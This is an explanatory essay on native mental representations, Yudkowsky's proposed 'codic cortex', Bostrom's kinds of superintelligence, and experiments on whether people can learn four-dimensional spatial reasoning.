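# Built-in representations for unfamiliar domains, and whether they would make a mind qualitatively superior

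## What does it mean for a mind to have a native representation of a domain?

A mind has a native representation of a domain when it holds information about that domain in a form that lets it pick out the important features quickly, in parallel and without deliberate reasoning. Human sight is a familiar example. Someone who opens a door sees a room, with its furniture and the people in it, without having to work any of this out. The same person reading an unfamiliar computer program usually goes through it piece by piece, keeping track of what each variable holds. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a machine could take in code, molecules or high-dimensional spaces roughly as people take in rooms, and that such a machine would be superior to us in kind, not just faster or equipped with more memory.

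### Seeing a room and reading a program

Psychologists test how much people see in a glance by showing them a photograph for a fraction of a second, covering it with a meaningless pattern and asking what was there. Reger, Vrabie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Actions at a glance* with thirty people and seventy photographs of everyday actions, at exposures from 33 to 500 milliseconds. The viewers wrote down what they had seen, and ten other people checked the descriptions against the pictures. After an adjustment for the difficulty of each picture, viewers had an even chance of getting the action right at 61 milliseconds, the objects at 68 and the scene at 84. A more specific answer, such as "doing pottery" where "working" would also have counted as right, took about 100 milliseconds.

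These times measure only how long the picture was shown. The brain keeps working after it disappears, and Reger and colleagues cite recordings of the brain's electrical activity that place the processing of actions roughly 170 to 345 milliseconds after the picture appears. According to *To Grasp the World at a Glance*, a review of work on attention and scenes, people who see a picture for 20 to 100 milliseconds get the gist but not much detail, and they often fail to identify individual objects.

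Reading code looks quite different. *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (da Costa and da Costa, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students as they worked out the output of programs only four to eight lines long, which did things like adding up a list. The students got the output right in 143 of 192 attempts. Some programs used a "while" loop, in which the programmer sets a counter and advances it by hand. The students' eyes kept returning to the two lines that manage the counter, which suggests that they had lost the count and were rebuilding it. A "for" loop handles the counting in one line, and the students reread it less, though with so few of them this difference could be chance. There was firmer evidence that they took longer over a "list comprehension", which packs a whole loop into a single dense expression, than over a "for" loop that did the same job. The difference was 55%.

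All of these readers were students. Experts read code less linearly than novices do, and *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) describes this finding as consistent across eye-tracking studies. "Line by line" therefore fits a learner better than a professional.

### The vocabulary

*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) defines a mental representation as a part of a cognitive system that stands for something else, often something outside the system. Its form matters most here, because the form determines what the mind can notice quickly and what it must work out. For example, a telephone directory sorted by name holds the same facts as one sorted by number, but finding out whose number you have takes much longer with the directory sorted by name.

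A module is a part of a mind specialized for one kind of information, such as the machinery that recognizes faces. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of modules in 1983. *Modularity* (Samuels, 2026) lists the features he had in mind, which include working fast, responding automatically, handling a narrow range of inputs and making little use of what the rest of the mind knows. Fodor's main examples were perceptual systems that pass their results on to central reasoning. He also thought modules were innate, but the proposals about AI don't depend on that, so "module" here covers inborn, designed and learned parts.

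A sensory modality is a system that extracts features from raw input and passes them to the rest of the mind. Vision, for example, extracts surfaces and objects from light on the retina. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a "codic cortex", a modality whose raw input would be program code.

Many of the features worth extracting are invariants, meaning they stay the same when the raw input changes. A yellow taxi looks yellow at noon and at dusk, although the light reaching the eye is very different. This extraction can fail, as in an example Martínez uses, where a white wall under a hidden red lamp looks like a red wall. In code, an obvious candidate is what a program computes, which doesn't change when somebody renames all the variables.

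Capacity is how much a mind can hold and process at once, whatever form the information takes. For a neural network, one might count the parameters or the computation spent on each answer. For people, psychologists mostly look at working memory, the few items a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once, as when multiplying 47 by 86 without paper. Miller and Buschman (2015), in *Working Memory Capacity*, use "cognitive capacity" to mean the number of items a person can hold in mind simultaneously.

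What counts as one item in memory depends on experience. A chunk is a group of elements that experience has bound into a single item. Chunks can nest, as when strokes make letters, letters make words, and words make phrases. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people memorized lists while the experimenters kept them from rehearsing silently. The participants recalled about three chunks whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs of words, so they remembered about twice as many words when the chunks were pairs.

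### A game in two forms

In *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978), the economist, psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon distinguished two ways in which representations can be equivalent. Two representations are informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other without loss. They are computationally equivalent if the same information can be extracted from each with about the same amount of computation. On this view, defining a representation requires specifying both how it organizes the data and which operations on the data are primitive, meaning fast.

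His example is a rectangle twice as long as it is high, with one line dividing it into two squares and another joining opposite corners of the rectangle. One can show that the lines cross inside the rectangle by proving it from the axioms of geometry, by writing down coordinates and solving a pair of equations, or by drawing the figure and looking. All three methods start from the same information, but most people would much prefer to draw the figure and look.

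Simon also made the point more sharply with a game called number scrabble. Two players take turns picking unused numbers from 1 to 9. The first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins.

Suppose Ann holds 4 and 6, Ben holds 5 and 2, and it is Ann's turn. The numbers 1, 3, 7, 8 and 9 remain. Ann first checks whether she can win at once. Her 4 and 6 make 10, so she needs 5, which Ben has. She then checks Ben's numbers. His 5 and 2 make 7, so he will win next turn with 8 unless she takes it. If she does, her 4 and 8 make 12 and her 6 and 8 make 14, so she could win on her next turn with either 3 or 1. Both are free, and Ben can take only one of them. Ann has to do four sums and remember the results, along with both hands and the numbers left.

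The square on the left arranges the numbers in a magic square. The one on the right shows the same position, with A for Ann's numbers and B for Ben's.

```
4  9  2        A  9  B
3  5  7        3  B  7
8  1  6        8  1  A
```

Every row, column and diagonal of the square sums to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. The game is therefore equivalent to tic-tac-toe. Anyone who has played tic-tac-toe sees that Ben is about to complete a diagonal and that Ann must take the bottom left corner. She then has three corners with two open lines between them, and she wins because Ben can block only one.

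The two versions of the game have the same legal moves, winning combinations and best play, and each can be rebuilt from the other. In Simon's terms, they are informationally equivalent but, for a human player, far from computationally equivalent. Players of the number version miss threats that would be obvious on the board. In the sample game on a teaching page, *ADD to 15*, the second player holds 5 and 8, the first player takes 6 instead of blocking with 2, and the second takes 2 to make 15 and wins.

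The square helps human players because human vision quickly picks out three marks in a line, and because most people have played tic-tac-toe. A simple program that checks both hands against a list of the eight winning triples gains nothing from the square. Whether a representation is native therefore depends on how well its form fits the operations that a particular mind performs quickly.

### Marks of a native representation

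Six signs seem useful for telling whether an expert, an animal or a neural network has a native representation of something. Seeing a room shows all six to a fair degree.

- Speed. The feature arrives in a fraction of a second. For machines the clock is a poor guide, since a computer can run through the eight triples faster than anyone can blink. The better comparison is with the same machine's own step-by-step reasoning.
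- Parallel extraction. Many features arrive together. Reger and colleagues read their results as fitting a view on which evidence about actions, objects and scenes builds up side by side.
- Invariance. The system reports the same feature when irrelevant details of the input change.
- Transfer. It works on new cases. The viewers in the glance experiment saw each photograph only once, so they could not have memorized the answers.
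- Little load on working memory. The person can do something else at the same time. People recognize briefly shown scenes almost as well while busy with a second demanding task, according to *Attention in natural scenes*. The evidence isn't all on one side, though: *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* describes a brain response to the meaning of a scene that weakens when attention is occupied.
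- Availability to the rest of thought. The person can reason about the result, plan with it and talk about it. The viewers could write down what they saw. By contrast, the pupil adjusts to the light quickly and without effort, but its adjustment gives its owner nothing to think about.

The last mark concerns only results. People cannot explain how they see depth, and this is normal on Fodor's account because the rest of the mind has little access to what goes on inside a module.

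The marks come in degrees, and a representation can have some without others. A table of memorized answers is fast and puts no strain on working memory, but it fails on new cases. A network might recognize a pattern however its details change and still be unable to use it in an argument. None of the marks depends on where a representation came from, so it can count as native whether it came from evolution, an engineer or ten years of practice.

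### Superior in what way?

The claim that such faculties would make a machine superior in kind is part of a wider discussion of what "superintelligence" could mean. In his 2014 book on the subject, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a qualitative sense, so it can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Bostrom compared this difference to the gap between humans and other animals, and to the gap between people who have a certain mental ability and people who lack it. He thought any of the three forms could eventually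 build the others, so all three could ultimately achieve the same things even though they differ in what they can do directly.

Superiority in speed or number is fairly easy to understand. Superiority in quality is harder, because calling a mind "smarter in kind" doesn't explain what makes it smarter. Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds includes two sorts of possible causes. One is greater capacity, such as better memory and more components than a skull can hold. The other is dedicated software, comparable to the human visual system, for domains where people have to rely on slow general reasoning.

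One answer is that better representations make a mind qualitatively superior. A mind with ordinary capacity that sees what a program does, as Ann sees the diagonal, would notice things that a person reading the same program never would. The rival answer is that greater capacity makes a mind qualitatively superior. Ann could also have won without the square if she had been able to hold all eight triples in mind and check both hands against them at once. On this view, a good representation mostly compensates for a small working memory, and a large enough mind could do without it.

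A third possibility is that capacity produces representations. Someone who plays the number game a thousand times will probably stop adding and start noticing threats. A mind with more room to store and compare games might make this shift sooner, or find patterns that a smaller one never would. If so, a large enough learner can develop the faculty from enough examples, without anyone designing it.

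Representation can also affect capacity. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* presents a model of a brain circuit that learns to group items and can then, in effect, hold more of them. A test that seems to measure capacity may therefore partly measure representation. The clearest evidence would come from cases where one stays fixed while the other changes. The number game is such a case, because Ann's working memory is the same size before and after somebody draws the square. It shows that changing the representation alone can make a large difference to a small mind. This is consistent with the capacity view, according to which the difference would disappear in a much larger mind.

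## What kinds of built-in intuition have been proposed for AI?

The most detailed proposal is for a built-in intuition for computer code. Yudkowsky described it on a mailing list in May 2000 and developed it in a long paper two years later. Other writers have since applied the idea to mental modules in general and to spaces with many dimensions.

### A cortex that sees code

Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, meant the comparison with the visual cortex literally. The visual cortex picks out edges, surfaces and objects, but it doesn't design furniture, and thoughts about what a chair is good for come afterwards. A codic cortex would likewise perceive code, and the rest of the mind would write it.

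His example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A human reads it line by line, works out what each line should do, and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do, which may not be what it does. An AI with a codic cortex would see all the code and all its features at once, "to the limits of working memory". The codic cortex would change what fills working memory, but the AI would still be limited by its capacity.

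The features would come in layers. A low-level feature would be a missing check for null pointers. A pointer is a memory address that a program uses to reach its data, and a program that follows an empty ("null") one usually crashes. Yudkowsky wanted the missing check to stand out as an edge does in a picture. Higher layers would contain structures that a human reader has to piece together, such as a search through possible moves. The top layer would contain modularity, meaning how cleanly a program divides into separate parts, and perhaps a feeling for elegance.

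He suggested that one way to build such a perception would be to run each line on about a hundred typical and special inputs and a thousand random ones. This would give a statistical picture of what the line does, which is weaker than a proof but available for almost any line.

### Why Deep Blue doesn't count

Yudkowsky thought that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not have a "chess cortex". It extracted features from single boards but not from the search tree, the branching record of possible continuations. As he understood its design, it would not have detected a pattern that recurred across the boards in the tree.

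He also held that a sensory modality is part of a larger mind, which forms concepts from what the modality delivers. He thought a modality alone is helpless in practice, though not by definition, and Deep Blue clearly wasn't helpless. Similarly, a spreadsheet suits budgets very well but isn't a modality, because it doesn't support forming concepts about them. An optimizing compiler, which translates programs and makes them faster, does some of what a codic cortex would do, just as drafting software does some of what a visual cortex does. Even Kasparov had no chess cortex in this sense, only a visual cortex and some extremely powerful concepts about what it showed him.

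The requirement that a modality be part of a larger mind corresponds to the last mark of a native representation, which is that the rest of the mind can use it. Without this requirement, any fast special-purpose program would count as a modality, and the proposal would mean only that computers are good at some things.

### Two programs for the same numbers

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked which features the codic cortex should extract. He took his answer from work on colour by the psychologist Roger Shepard, who asked why human eyes have three kinds of cone, the cells that respond to colour. The way natural surfaces reflect light varies along roughly five to seven dimensions, so three kinds of cone can't tell all surfaces apart. But natural lighting, measured under 622 different conditions of weather and time of day, varied along only three. According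 to Shepard, we have three kinds of cone because that is how many it takes to compensate for the lighting, so that a surface looks the same colour each time we see it.

The lesson for a designer doesn't depend on the biology, which is open to doubt because most mammals live under the same sky with two kinds of cone. Yudkowsky's advice was to look for invariants and not just regularities. He asked what a codic cortex would have to extract to see a recursive program and an iterative program for the Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it) as "the same piece of code".

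Here are two such programs in Python. The first is recursive, so it calls itself. The second is iterative and updates two running values in a loop.

```
def f(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return f(n - 1) + f(n - 2)

def g(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for i in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

The two texts have little in common, but the programs compute the same numbers when run with n = 6. In g, the variable a takes the values 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The recursive program makes 25 calls, counting the first, and calls that receive 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 return 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 respectively. So the method of running each line on many inputs would find the same numbers inside both programs. A system that also recorded where the numbers come from would find the same rule in both: start with 0 and 1, and keep adding the last two.

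To see the programs as the same, a codic cortex would have to ignore the variable names, the difference between a loop and a function that calls itself, and the order in which the values appear. It would have to keep the starting values, because if g started from 2 and 1, it would produce a different sequence: 2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 11.

It is less clear how a codic cortex should treat running time. For n = 30, the recursive program makes 2,692,537 calls, while the iterative one runs its loop 30 times. Many computer scientists would call these two algorithms rather than two versions of one. Yudkowsky compared the problem to seeing a chess pawn. When you tilt a pawn, you see that it is the same pawn and that it has tilted. A codic cortex could similarly treat the number sequence as the object and the running time as something like its orientation.

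f and g also differ when given −3, for which f returns −3 and g returns 0. Whether that makes them different programs depends on whether anybody will ever call them with a negative number, which you can't tell from the code alone.

### Rice's theorem and fallible perception

A computer scientist might object that Rice's theorem makes the idea impossible. The theorem, published in 1953, is about properties of what a program computes, such as "it computes the Fibonacci numbers". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

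Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for Fibonacci programs. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result and then computes g(n). The new program computes the Fibonacci numbers if P eventually stops, and produces nothing if P runs forever. We could therefore find out whether P stops by running the checker on the new program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

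The theorem rules out a checker that covers all programs, always answers and never errs. Human vision doesn't meet any of these standards for scenes, and we still find it useful. Yudkowsky thought that a modality able to analyse any possible code equally well would probably be a design mistake. In the eye, only the first layer of cells works on every possible pattern of light. The next layer relies on regularities of our kind of world, and most patterns a screen could display would look like static to us. A codic cortex could rely on the habits of human programmers in the same way. It could recognize f and g, and give up on a program that begins by running some unknown P.

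A more troublesome objection is that code has little of the redundancy that vision depends on. One patch of a painted wall is much like the next, and we can ignore a speck without missing anything important. But changing the plus sign in g to a minus sign makes every second number from the third onwards negative. A mind that perceived code would have to notice this one character, yet ignore the complete rewriting that turns f into g.

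Running the code exposes the minus sign error, because the wrong values appear immediately. It is less reliable for faults that show up only on unusual inputs. For example, a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers directly from a formula, using ordinary rounded arithmetic, works until n is a little over 70. A test on small numbers would miss the errors that start there. Deliberately deceptive code is even harder to catch this way, and the Underhanded C Contest used to invite programmers to hide malicious behaviour in programs that looked innocent.

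So Rice's theorem does not rule out fallible perception, which could show an AI what a program probably does and where to look for problems. But to certify that the program is safe, the AI would still need slow reasoning, such as a proof about that particular program.

### Native to programming

In the last part of the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and has to work one pixel at a time. He thought this was why our programs are so fragile. An AI's designers could give it modalities for a simple teaching language, the procedures its own mind uses, the language of its source code and the machine code underneath. He called such an AI "native to the world of programming" because code would be its surroundings, as rooms and objects are ours.

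He concluded that an AI with a codic cortex might beat people at programming before it matched their general intelligence. Since the AI itself consists of code, it could then use this skill to improve its other abilities.

*Singularity and the codic cortex*, a critique on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies, argues that a mind is unlikely to have a special organ that is much better at programming than the rest of the mind is at everything else. It grants that computers are good at the bookkeeping side of programming, but argues that the hard part is inventing concepts and understanding the program's subject, such as payroll or the weather, which takes the whole mind. It also points out that people have already become far more productive programmers by inventing better languages and ideas, with no change to their brains.

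This seems right about programming as a whole, and today's language models fit it fairly well, since they learned to code along with many other skills. But it doesn't address the narrower claim about seeing code. An AI that noticed every missing check at a glance would have an advantage even if it understood payroll no better than its human colleagues.

### Beyond code

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, made the general case for new mental modules. A problem stated generally has endless possible solutions, so a system needs some predisposition toward the right ones. Efficient methods exploit regularities in a domain. For example, finding a name in a list of a million takes about twenty comparisons if the list is sorted and up to a million if it isn't. Sotala concluded that a mind able to design its own modules might eventually outperform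 biological minds in any domain, even without better hardware. A module for designing modules would be especially valuable.

According to his paper, performance on a benchmark for production planning improved about 43 million times between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. This shows that a change of method can improve performance more than a large increase in computing power, though it is only one benchmark, and a better algorithm isn't necessarily a new way of perceiving.

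"Any domain" is too strong, however, because a module can exploit only regularities that exist. A module for fair lottery draws, for example, would be useless. Sotala's argument also leaves open whether a designer must supply the right predisposition or a general learner could acquire it from examples.

Bostrom reached a similar idea from human deficits. In the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, he mentioned people with congenital amusia, who can't recognize or hum simple tunes but are normal in most other respects. This suggests that some talents need special circuitry as well as general brainpower, so there could be other talents that no human has because no human has the circuitry. Bostrom thought a mind with such talents could gain enormously even if it had no more computing power than a human brain. This is a pure form of the representation view, since it holds capacity fixed. *Superintelligence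 5* proposes listing such talents and working out what people could achieve if they had them.

Amusia is good evidence that specialized circuitry exists, but weak evidence that adding such circuitry would transform a mind. People with amusia miss a great deal of pleasure from music, but they can still be excellent lawyers or physicists. Language would be a better example, because people use it in nearly all their thinking.

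Sotala suggested that new modalities might suit "various domains" without saying which. *Dimensions of Spatial Perception* (2025), an engineer's blog essay, proposes training an AI to perceive spaces of four, ten or twenty dimensions directly. A human viewer can't see all the data in a three-dimensional graph and would miss more in a four-dimensional one, but the AI would see all of it. It could then notice when the same shape appeared in quite different combinations of variables. The essay adds that astronomers with this ability might have found something like the heliocentric theory much sooner.

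The astronomical example is weak. Early astronomers had to discover that they were watching from a moving planet. They didn't need more dimensions, because two angles and a time are enough to describe a planet's place in the sky. Noticing similar shapes across many variables is a better use for the faculty, but the essay includes no experiment showing that an AI would benefit.

Molecules fit Yudkowsky's recipe well. Rotating a molecule or renumbering its atoms doesn't change it, so a modality for chemistry should ignore those changes. But a molecule's mirror image can act quite differently in the body, so the modality should distinguish between mirror images.

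Some people who expect superintelligence put little weight on new faculties. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, bases its argument mainly on how fast machines could think and on the fact that they can be copied. By its estimate, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one nerve impulse. It mentions better quality of thought only as a further advantage.

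### From a missing module to a superior mind

All the proposals about new faculties involve some version of the following argument:

1. People lack a module for some domain.
2. The domain has regularities that a module could pick up.
3. A mind with the module would do much better in the domain than people can with reasoning, practice and tools.
4. Doing much better in the domain would make the mind superior in kind.

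The first two premises aren't enough. Bats can navigate by echoes in the dark, and few people can do anything similar. But we have built sonar, and nobody concludes that bats are our intellectual superiors.

The second premise fails where the outcome depends heavily on chance. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real-world tasks leave AI as much room to surpass people as chess did. In many tasks, even the best forecaster will make some errors. This is a reason to doubt that new faculties would help much with predicting elections, for example. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would help with code, because most programs do the same thing every time they get the same input.

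The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no natural way to combine a mind's many abilities into a single level of intelligence. They expect AI systems to surpass people in some domains, fall short in others and sometimes make errors that few humans would make. On their view, an excellent result in one domain doesn't show broad ability outside it. Yudkowsky himself allowed that an AI could be "substantially inferior" to humans overall but excel in a few domains because it had new modalities for them.

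One good module could be enough to make an AI "superior in kind" if that means being able to do something that people in practice cannot, but the module would have to improve most of what the mind does if it means being superior to us in the way we are superior to other animals. A module for understanding code is the strongest candidate, because an AI could use it to change the rest of itself. But seeing what a program does is only part of knowing how to make a mind better, so an AI might notice every bug in its own source code and still not know what to change to become a better physicist.

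## Can people learn to reason in four spatial dimensions?

Some people can learn to find their way through a four-dimensional maze on a computer screen with a few hours of practice. It is much more doubtful that they come to perceive four dimensions as they perceive a room. The question matters for the proposals for built-in faculties, which assume that people lack a module for domains such as high-dimensional space. If practice could give a person something like a native representation of four dimensions, a machine might also acquire one from experience, without anyone having to design it.

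### One more direction

Three lines can meet at right angles to one another at any point in ordinary space: one running left and right, one up and down, and one forward and back. A fourth spatial dimension would allow one more line at right angles to all three. This dimension has nothing to do with time. Nobody can point along it, but calculating with it is easy. A position takes four numbers instead of three, and Pythagoras' theorem gains a term, so a point 1 unit along each of the four axes is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 units from the origin.

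The four-dimensional (4D) counterpart of a cube is a hypercube. A square has 4 corners, a cube 8 and a hypercube 16. A square is bounded by four lines, a cube by six squares, and a hypercube by eight cubes.

Rotation takes more getting used to. A simple rotation mixes two directions and leaves the others alone. When you turn to the right, for example, what was in front of you ends up on your left, but the ceiling stays above you. Three axes make three pairs, which give the rotations pilots call yaw, pitch and roll. Four axes make six pairs, so a 4D object can turn in six planes. Rotations that involve the new axis can turn an object into its mirror image. If you flip over an L cut out of paper, you get its mirror image, which you can't get by keeping the L flat on the table. In the same way, someone who could flip a left-hand glove through the fourth dimension would get a right-hand glove.

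Nobody can build a 4D object, so experimenters can only show people its shadow or its parts. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews the methods. A projection is a shadow of the object in fewer dimensions, like a drawing of a cube on paper. The shadow of a hypercube can look like a small cube inside a large one, with the corners joined. Slicing shows the viewer one three-dimensional cross-section at a time. When a ball passes through a flat sheet, its cross-section starts as a dot, grows into a disc and shrinks again. Similarly, a 4D ball passing through our space would look like a tiny ball that swelled and then shrank. In the rotation method, the viewer watches the object's visible shape change as it turns in 4D.

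None of these is the natural way to see in 4D. Ogmen and colleagues point out that physics and the anatomy of the eye determine how a 3D scene falls on the retina, but a 4D scene can be projected in infinitely many ways, and it isn't clear which is best.

The psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang, who has run several of the experiments, distinguished two abilities that a viewer would need: assembling pieces into a whole, and imagining a 4D space for the whole to occupy. According to Flicker (2004), in *Notes from Frances Wang's lecture on Multi-Dimensional Comprehension*, she had little doubt that people could assemble the pieces, because human vision constantly builds solid scenes from the flat images in two eyes. She most doubted that people could imagine the space. She first studied assembly with flat figures. People looked at a random four-sided figure through a narrow gap, or watched its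 corners as dots sliding along a line while the figure turned, and then tried to draw it.

### Rooms in four dimensions

Around 2000, Michael D'Zmura and Greg Seyranian ran experiments in 4D worlds that resembled the action games of the time. The Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D*, a web page about the work, describes a world in which gravity held players to a floor with three dimensions instead of two. The two directions along the extra axis were called "nim" and "bor", and the screen showed one 3D slice at a time. Players searched eighteen connected rooms for a yellow hyperbox, then rushed back home to touch a red one. Their return times fell rapidly as they learned the layout.

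Learning to navigate needn't require much geometry. A passenger can learn to cross a city by underground by remembering the order of the stations, without knowing the compass directions. Ogmen and colleagues raise the same doubt about navigation tasks in general, because there is evidence that people may rely on a graph (a record of which places connect) rather than a geometrical map.

D'Zmura and Seyranian also set a harder task, with a home room and three other rooms joined by various kinds of turn. On reaching the last room, players had to guess the direction and straight-line distance to the home room. All improved, but only two showed that they could take every available kind of 4D rotation into account.

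Missing information probably wasn't the problem, because D'Zmura and a graduate student, Ma Ge, worked out that moving pictures of a rigid 4D object contain enough information to recover its shape. In Simon's terms, such pictures can be informationally equivalent to the object but far from computationally equivalent for most human viewers.

### Pointing back to the start

Aflalo and Graziano reported the most detailed test in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008). They studied path integration, which means keeping track of the way back to a starting point by adding up the lengths and turns of a route. Desert ants are good at this, heading straight home after wandering for metres in search of food.

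Five adults installed the mazes on their own computers and played when they liked, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. Each 4D maze was a single corridor with four straight stretches, each three to six boxes long, and three right-angle bends. One bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went "hot" or "cold", the names for the two directions of the fourth axis. Parts further toward hot looked redder, and parts further toward cold looked bluer. Players could move only forward and backward, so at each bend they had to rotate until the next stretch lay straight ahead. A hot or cold bend looked like a dead end to beginners.

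At the end of the corridor, with the start out of sight behind three bends, players rotated until a crosshair pointed to where they thought the start was. The program then showed them their error in degrees. Random pointing gives an average error of 90 degrees. The program contained 100 mazes chosen at random from the 12,288 possible 4D mazes, so players rarely saw the same one twice.

The table gives each subject's average error in degrees, over the first and last ten 4D mazes and the last ten 3D mazes.

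| Subject | 4D mazes played | Minutes in 4D | First ten, 4D | Last ten, 4D | Last ten, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97.2 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 78.6 | 15.6 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64.3 | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62.1 | 16.8 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 164 | 215 | 72.5 | 28.1 | 14.8 |

The first four subjects improved in two steps. Subject 1's error fell well below chance within about 20 mazes, averaged 46 degrees over the next 120 without improving, and then fell again. Subject 3's second improvement came abruptly at around the thirtieth maze. Subject 5 stopped playing without making a second improvement.

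A player could do much better than 90 degrees with ordinary 3D skill. To find out how much better, Aflalo and Graziano simulated a player that handled three dimensions perfectly but couldn't handle a fourth. It ignored the first corridor and pointed to the beginning of the second.

If all four corridors are 1 unit long and each runs along a different axis, the end of the maze is √4 = 2 units from the start and √3 units from the beginning of the second corridor. The forgotten first corridor joins those two places and is at right angles to the other three corridors. The three points therefore form a right-angled triangle with sides of 1, √3 and 2, and the simulated player's error is the angle at the end of the maze, which is exactly 30 degrees. In the real mazes, where the corridors varied in length, its error averaged 28 degrees. A second simulated player, as inaccurate in 3D as Subject 1,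 averaged 38 degrees.

Subject 5 performed almost exactly as well as the perfect 3D player. The other four outperformed it by margins that chance would produce about one time in a thousand or less. Aflalo and Graziano concluded that these four had learned 4D path integration, and that the brain's navigation machinery is not a built-in model of 3D space.

### A shortcut through the maze

According to Ogmen and colleagues, Wang objected that a player could solve this task algebraically, without building a 4D representation. The design of the mazes makes the algebraic solution surprisingly easy.

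When you turn right, whatever was behind you ends up on your right. The same goes for other directions: whatever was behind you moves to the side you turn toward. Suppose the corridors are 5, 4, 6 and 3 boxes long and the bends go right, up and hot. The player can keep a running record of where the start lies:

```
                      right   up   hot   behind
after corridor 1        0      0    0      5
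after turning right     5      0    0      0
after corridor 2        5      0    0      4
after turning up        5      4    0      0
after corridor 3        5      4    0      6
after turning hot       5      4    6      0
after corridor 4        5      4    6      3
```

Because every maze had just one bend along each axis, later turns don't change a distance the player has already memorized. If the first bend was to the right, the start always lies to the player's right by the length of the first corridor. The same rule applies to the second and third corridors and their bends, and the start lies behind the player by the length of the last corridor. The player needs to remember four lengths and three turns but doesn't have to picture anything.

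A subject using a cruder rule would ignore the corridor lengths and, at the end of every maze, turn 135 degrees toward the side of the first bend, then 35 degrees toward the side of the second, then 30 degrees toward the side of the third. This rule is correct, apart from rounding, when the corridors are equally long. For corridors of three to six boxes, its average error is roughly 12 to 15 degrees, depending on how one counts the corner boxes. The final errors of subjects 1, 2 and 4 were at least that large.

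Aflalo and Graziano considered whether people might combine 3D reasoning with a simple trick for the extra corridor. They rejected this because rotation mixes all four dimensions, so a corridor that was once ahead may later be below the player or on the hot side. Rotation does mix the dimensions, but in these mazes the mixing follows a simple pattern. The shortcut fails if the player makes extra rotations between the bends without allowing for them.

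Aflalo and Graziano write that the subjects' strategies are unknown, so some may have used such a rule. Anyone who found one by chance would have seen their score improve after each maze, and a sudden improvement could come from finding a rule as easily as from an insight into 4D space. The score of 28 degrees therefore excludes a player with only 3D skill, but not one with a good rule. Subject 3's 7.6 degrees is too accurate for the cruder version of the rule, so this subject must have taken the lengths into account somehow.

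The shortcut might also help explain why Subjects 1 and 3 ended with smaller errors in 4D than in 3D. In the 3D mazes, at least two of the four corridors had to run along the same axis, so the record was less tidy. However, ten mazes are too few to support firm conclusions about these differences.

A person can hold a record of four numbers in working memory, but a maze of the same kind with twenty dimensions would require a record of twenty numbers, and most of us would need paper. A computer could still keep that record without any spatial faculty.

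Whether someone who keeps this record is "representing" four dimensions depends partly on the definition. Wang and Street (2013), in *What counts as the evidence for three-dimensional and four-dimensional spatial representations?*, propose a generous standard in which above-chance performance on a new shortcut or spatial reasoning task is enough, even if the person is inaccurate or codes each dimension separately. By that standard, a player with the four-number record has a 4D representation. But it isn't a native one, because working out the answer takes deliberate reasoning and a good part of working memory.

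### Distances, angles and hypervolume

Other experiments asked people to judge the geometry of 4D objects. Ogmen and colleagues describe one from 2009 by Ambinder, Wang and others, in which four adults watched successive slices of a "4D tetrahedron", the 4D counterpart of a triangular pyramid, then judged the distance between two corners or the orientation of a face. They got no feedback on their answers. The true values accounted for 29% to 81% of the variation in the answers, depending on the person and the task.

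In *A case study on human learning of four-dimensional objects in virtual reality* (Wang, 2009), a single experienced observer could judge distances in the same kind of object when it moved through the slice, when it turned, and when the display was a projection. The observer could do this just by watching, without controlling the object.

The viewers may not have imagined a 4D object, though. A distance is a one-dimensional property, and someone can estimate it by combining the gap between two corners in the picture with the time between their appearances. If these correspond to 3 and 4 units, the corners are 5 units apart. Poon's notes on a talk by Wang record her conclusion that people were not calculating, but also include the question "imagery: 4D or 3D movie?" A viewer could remember the slices as a film of a solid changing shape, and use that memory to answer.

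Wang agreed that lengths and angles were too simple, so in 2014 she asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the amount of 4D space an object fills. A box with sides of 2, 3, 4 and 5 units has a hypervolume of 120. The participants watched the objects rotate and received no feedback. Their answers rose with the true hypervolumes, with regression coefficients from 0.44 to 0.73. Wang concluded that people can represent a property that exists only in 4D.

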